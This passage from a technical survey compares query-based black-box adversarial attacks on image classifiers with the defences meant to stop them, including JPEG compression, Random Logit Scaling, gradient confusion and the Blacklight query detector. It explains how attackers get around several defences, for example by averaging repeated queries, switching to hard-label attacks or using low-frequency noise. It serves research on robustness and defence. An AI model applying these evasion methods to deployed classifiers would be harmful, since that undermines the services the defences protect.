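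Transformers aren't always harder to attack. Tariolle and Yger's Square Attack succeeded on every picture against ViT-B/16 but on only 81% against ResNet-50. These figures measure how hard a network is to attack, not how many queries the spatial prior saves. A test of DPAttack on a vision transformer comes closer to measuring this. With fixed splits, starting with the same sign everywhere succeeded on far more pictures than starting from independent noise, so smooth patterns evidently help against transformers too.

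The patches do give a reason to expect breaks in the gradient. ViT-B/16 multiplies each patch by the same matrix E. If δⱼ is the upstream gradient at output j of a patch, the gradient at pixel p in that patch is

gₚ = Σⱼ Eⱼₚ · δⱼ

The gradients at two neighbouring pixels in one patch depend on the same δs, so they are similar if E has similar entries for both pixels. When a patch border separates the two pixels, their gradients depend on different δs, and if those δs are uncorrelated, so are the gradients, however smooth E is. In a convolutional layer with stride 1, by contrast, the gradients at any two adjacent pixels depend on mostly the same upstream values.

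Attention could make the upstream values of neighbouring patches similar, but the gradient could still jump at the boundary between them. If two patches had identical upstream values, their gradients would be identical too, and the right edge of one would meet the left edge of the other. These edges would match only if the gradient pattern within a patch had similar values at its left and right edges.

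Even a complete loss of correlation across patch borders would have a limited effect, because only 13 of the 223 adjacent pairs in a row of pixels straddle a border. Tiles of 8 × 8 pixels fit exactly inside the patches and wouldn't be affected. Large squares would be affected more, because the contributions of different patches would cancel as often as they added up. The gain from a common sign then couldn't exceed 256, the number of pixels in a patch.

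Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a transformer's gradient had a slightly lower average frequency than ResNet-50's, so it isn't rougher overall, but an average over the whole picture can hide jumps at the patch borders. None of these tests compared gradient entries on the two sides of a border, and whether the gradient stays smooth there is still unknown.

### Adversarially trained networks

Training on attacked pictures takes much more computation than ordinary training and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Whether it changes the query saving depends on which part of the gradient it removes.

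Suppose that 8 × 8 tiles capture a quarter of the gradient's squared length, and training then removes three quarters of the rest. The captured share rises from 25% to 57%, and the gain rises from 16 to 37, but only because each step with independent noise now makes a third less progress. The slope along tile noise hasn't changed, so an attacker who uses tiles progresses no faster than before.

In the frequency-band experiment on ImageNet, hardening weakened the unrestricted attack far more than the low-frequency one. This suggests a smoother gradient, but the evidence is indirect.

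Attacks fail more often on adversarially trained networks, with or without a spatial prior. Even with exact gradients and all frequencies available, Sharma and colleagues' attack failed on 45% of the pictures on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. A query attack that estimates the same gradients can't be expected to do better, however many queries it makes. This limit isn't strict, because some networks seem robust only when their useful gradients are hidden. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack, which doesn't follow local gradients, can outperform gradient-based attacks with full access to the network on standard benchmarks.

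Training a classifier to resist small changes to every pixel may not protect it against large changes to a few pixels. An attack that paints strokes over 2% of the picture needed fewer queries on two versions of ResNet-50 trained this way than on the ordinary network.

### JPEG compression and 3-bit colour

A defence would weaken the spatial prior if it reduced the share of the gradient that lies in smooth patterns. JPEG compression and reduced colour depth increase that share, because they suppress rough noise more than smooth noise. Defences that falsify scores or look for repeated queries don't change the gradient, and they hinder query attacks whether or not those attacks use the prior.

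Guo and colleagues ran the boundary attack and its low-frequency version on 1,000 pictures against a ResNet-50 whose inputs were first either JPEG-compressed at quality 75 or reduced to 3 bits (eight levels) per colour. They used only pictures that the network still classified correctly after this step. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency attack reduced the average mean squared error to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries, without using any information about which defence was in place.

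JPEG cuts the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, applies the DCT to each block, and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step, which is small for slow waves and large for fast ones. In the standard brightness table at quality 75, the step is 8 for the flat wave and up to 61 for fast waves, with pixel values running from 0 to 255.

A mean squared error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical change of 8 levels per pixel. In a grey-scale picture, independent noise of this strength changes each of a block's 64 coefficients by about 8. Most photographs have little content in the fastest waves, so rounding returns those coefficients to zero and removes the noise in them. Low-frequency noise with r = 1/8 and the same total strength changes the flat wave's coefficient alone by about 50, six times the rounding step, and nearly all of this noise survives the rounding.

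Reducing the colour depth rounds each pixel value separately to the nearest of eight levels, which are 0.14 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so it doesn't select frequencies. A change of 0.03 moves only about a fifth of the pixels to another level, and each of those moves by 0.14. Over a patch of 64 pixels with varied values, these jumps average out to roughly 0.03, so a smooth change survives as a change in the patch's average, with some added grain. Independent noise has no such average to preserve, and the rounding errors in each wave are stronger than the noise.

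Guo and colleagues say this is because such defences don't usually act on low frequencies. The longer sidesteps in their low-frequency attack may also have contributed, since rounding is less likely to erase longer steps, whatever their shape. Longer steps alone didn't help on the undefended network, but they might help against a defended one.

The defences also slow the low-frequency attack. It needed an average of 2,926 queries to reach an error of about 0.0003 on the undefended network, but about ten times as many to reach an error three times as large on the defended one. The ordinary attack made no progress against the defences, so the spatial prior helps more with them than without them.

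A demonstration on Google Cloud Vision, using one photograph of a dog, showed a similar contrast. After 1,000 queries, the low-frequency attack had found a fairly unobtrusive change that replaced the service's top label. The ordinary attack hadn't found a small enough change after 8,000.

### Dashed Line Defense

Score-based attacks depend on comparing losses, so a defender can mislead attackers by returning altered scores. AAA, a defence from 2022, leaves the predicted class unchanged but adjusts the scores so that the loss appears to rise over many short intervals in which it is really falling. An attacker who keeps only apparent improvements gets stuck, but can make progress again by changing direction after a run of failures. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues on CIFAR-10, changing direction in this way raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%.

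*Dashed Line Defense*, from February 2026, tries to make both directions unreliable. Let L be the margin between the score of the predicted class and its strongest rival, which the attacker wants to push below zero. The defence divides the possible values of L into intervals of length τ, each starting at some value b, and returns one of two false margins:

high = b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

low = b + hτ − h(L − b)

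When the true margin falls, the high value falls and the low value rises. Each interval is divided into narrow bands that alternate between the two values, and the defence returns the value for the band containing L. The experiments used τ = 6 and h = 0.3, with 25 bands for the high value in each interval.

At these settings, an attacker whose picture has a true margin of 2.8 sees a margin of 0.96. If the next change lowers the true margin to 2.7, the attacker sees 3.69, or 1.02 if the change lowers it to 2.6. Both changes are improvements, but the attacker sees the margin rise. A change that raises the true margin to 5.9 would show as 0.03, which would look like the best result so far.

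The attacker can escape by making a change large enough to reach the next interval down. A theorem for a version that picks the high value at random with probability p limits the chance of success, even with unlimited queries, to

p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋

where s is the most that one step can change the true margin, and the original picture has a margin of at least τ. With p = 1/2 and τ = 6, the limit is 0.05% for s = 0.5 but 25% for s = 2. The guarantee is therefore weakest against attacks that make large changes per query, and Square Attack's big uniform squares are designed to do exactly that.

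The tests covered 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ε = 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The defence lowered Square Attack's success rate from 98.4% to 27.7% on the WideResNet, from 96.9% to 23.6% on a RegNet and from 84.9% to 9.0% on MaxViT-T. It did not reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures because it never changes the predicted class. The results are accuracies after the attack and do not include mean query counts.

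Three modified versions of Square Attack served as adaptive attacks. The most successful sometimes accepts a change that appears to make the attack worse, with a probability that shrinks over time. It succeeded on 39.1% of images against the defended WideResNet but only 41.9% against the undefended one, so it is a weak attack even without the defence. An adaptive attack that remained strong on the undefended network would be a more demanding test.

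### Random Logit Scaling

Logits are the raw class scores from which a network computes its probabilities. Dashtbani and colleagues' defence, published in July 2026, multiplies all the logits by the same random positive number m and draws a new m for every query. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but the ratio between any two probabilities changes to

p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)^m

If two classes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the true gap is 0.2. The attacker sees a gap of 0.10 with m = 0.5 and 0.97 with m = 10, so the random value of m changes the apparent loss far more than a small change to the picture does. If m happens to be small early in a random search, the search records a falsely low loss and then rejects real improvements for a long time.

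The table shows success rates and mean query counts for successful attacks on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. It includes an older defence that adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every input, which lowers accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3%, 1,406 | 97.0%, 2,092 | 57.8%, 2,572 | 56.9%, 2,651 |
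| Bandit attack with tiles | 99.6%, 428 | 53.2%, 598 | 54.2%, 433 | 27.5%, 21 |
| SignHunter | 100%, 314 | 64.5%, 401 | 24.5%, 84 | 21.4%, 104 |
| Square Attack | 100%, 74 | 85.9%, 133 | 59.6%, 188 | 48.5%, 14 |

With the widest range of m, Square Attack's mean query count falls from 74 to 14 even though the defence is working. This is because the mean excludes failed attacks, and the attacks that still succeed do so almost at once.

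Randomising a classifier's scores can eliminate an attack's query saving without affecting the smoothness of the gradient. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, NES needs 3.1 times as many queries as the bandit attack on the undefended network, but with input noise the bandit attack needs 2.1 times as many as NES. The difference in search procedure probably explains this reversal. NES averages 60 samples before each step, which cancels much of the noise, whereas the bandit attack updates its memory after every pair of queries and never discards an error.

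Tiles should make an attack more tolerant of noise if the search procedure stays the same, because the loss changes more along smooth directions. Testing this would require running the bandit attack with and without tiles against each defence.

Random Logit Scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, but it distorts the confidence scores that honest users see. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range of m. Dashtbani and colleagues therefore advise caution where users rely on the probabilities, as in medical decisions.

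Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who repeats each query and averages the answers. Against the narrower range on CIFAR-10, a hundred repetitions raised Square Attack's success rate to 74.1%, with a mean of 2,195 queries. Without the defence, the attack succeeded on every image, with a mean of 115 queries. They acknowledge that enough repetition can cancel the randomness.

### Gradient confusion

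Averaging doesn't help against a defence that always gives the same false answer to the same picture. Javeri and colleagues proposed one in October 2026. Unlike the two previous defences, it needs the network's own gradients. Let f be the true margin and f̃ the margin that the attacker would compute from the returned probabilities. For each query, the defence looks for probabilities that minimise

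⟨∇f, ∇f̃⟩

subject to a limit of 0.5 on the summed absolute change in the probabilities. A negative value would mean that a step which appears to lower the margin really raises it. Finding the exact minimum is impractical, so the defence assumes that the altered logits respond to the pixels as the true ones do. On ImageNet it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities, then restores the correct top class if the optimisation has changed it.

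If θ is the angle between the two gradients, the attacker makes a wrong decision about a small random step with probability θ/π. For ten ImageNet pictures, the average angle ranged from 24° to 84°. During attacks on ten CIFAR-10 pictures, it stayed around 25° to 28°, or about 15% wrong decisions, compared with about 5% for AAA. A 15% error rate would slow a random search but seems too low to stop one, so the angle probably explains only part of the effect.

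The formula assumes noise without a preferred direction. For an attacker who searches only smooth patterns, the relevant angle is between the smooth parts of the two gradients. The defence doesn't separately control this angle, which could be larger or smaller than θ.

With a limit of 1,000 queries, gradient confusion lowered Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 30.7%, and the mean number of queries in successful attacks fell from 112 to 11. The bandit attack's success rate fell from 98.0% to 28.1%, and SignHunter's from 99.0% to 14.5%. On the vision transformer, gradient confusion lowered Square Attack's success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA lowered it further, to 26.7%.

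The defence doesn't reduce accuracy and adds about 15% to the time per query. It distorts the probabilities more than its competitors do, with an average summed change of 0.58 compared with 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling. The 0.58 average exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales the probabilities after the optimisation.

Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive attackers on the transformer. The one that averaged ten answers succeeded 24.0% of the time, and the one that changed direction after failures succeeded 30.1% of the time. Both did worse than the plain Square Attack, so neither tactic is well suited to attacking this defence, and the results are little evidence of how it would fare against a method designed for it. On the same network, changing direction raised the success rate against AAA to 40.5%.

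### The label remains true

All three defences leave the top class unchanged, so an attacker can ignore the scores and use a hard-label attack. DPAttack, a recent attack of this kind, fooled ResNet-50 on every picture with an average of 180 queries, about two and a half times the 74 that Square Attack needs there with unaltered scores. Dashtbani and colleagues underrate such recent attacks when they call the weakness limited because hard-label attacks take thousands of queries.

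False scores therefore can't force an attacker to use many more queries than the best hard-label attack needs on the same network. DPAttack is efficient partly because it starts from a blocky pattern, so the spatial prior also helps keep that limit low.

### Blacklight

A defender can detect attacks from a record of past queries, without altering the classifier's answers. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) detects them by the similarity of the pictures they send. Even when an attack needs few queries, most of them are slight variations of one picture, and ordinary users rarely send such sequences.

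For each query, Blacklight computes a fingerprint, a small set of hash values taken from samples of the picture. Similar pictures share many of these values. If a new fingerprint matches an earlier one closely enough, Blacklight flags the query as part of an attack. It compares queries from all accounts, so spreading an attack over many accounts doesn't hide it. Blacklight clears its records every day or two to limit storage.

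Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks, including NES, the Parsimonious attack and HopSkipJump. It detected all but the boundary attack within two to six queries. The boundary attack, which starts from a different picture, took fewer than 40 queries on average to detect. For the other attacks, Blacklight flagged more than 90% of queries. No attack succeeded when it rejected the flagged queries, whereas attackers who persisted against an earlier detector succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

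The spatial prior offers little protection against this kind of detection. Even the Parsimonious attack, which moves whole blocks, used a median of 237 queries on Inception v3, far more than Blacklight needed to detect it. Halving the number of queries doesn't help an attacker if the defender detects the attack by the sixth query. Li and colleagues also simulated attackers with perfect gradient estimates, who need far fewer queries than any real black-box attacker. Blacklight detected all the attacks that imitated the Carlini–Wagner method and 81% of those that imitated projected gradient descent.

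These are the developers' own tests, and later work was less favourable. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) tested Blacklight and similar detectors against attacks adapted to them, and their paper's title states the conclusion: *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*.
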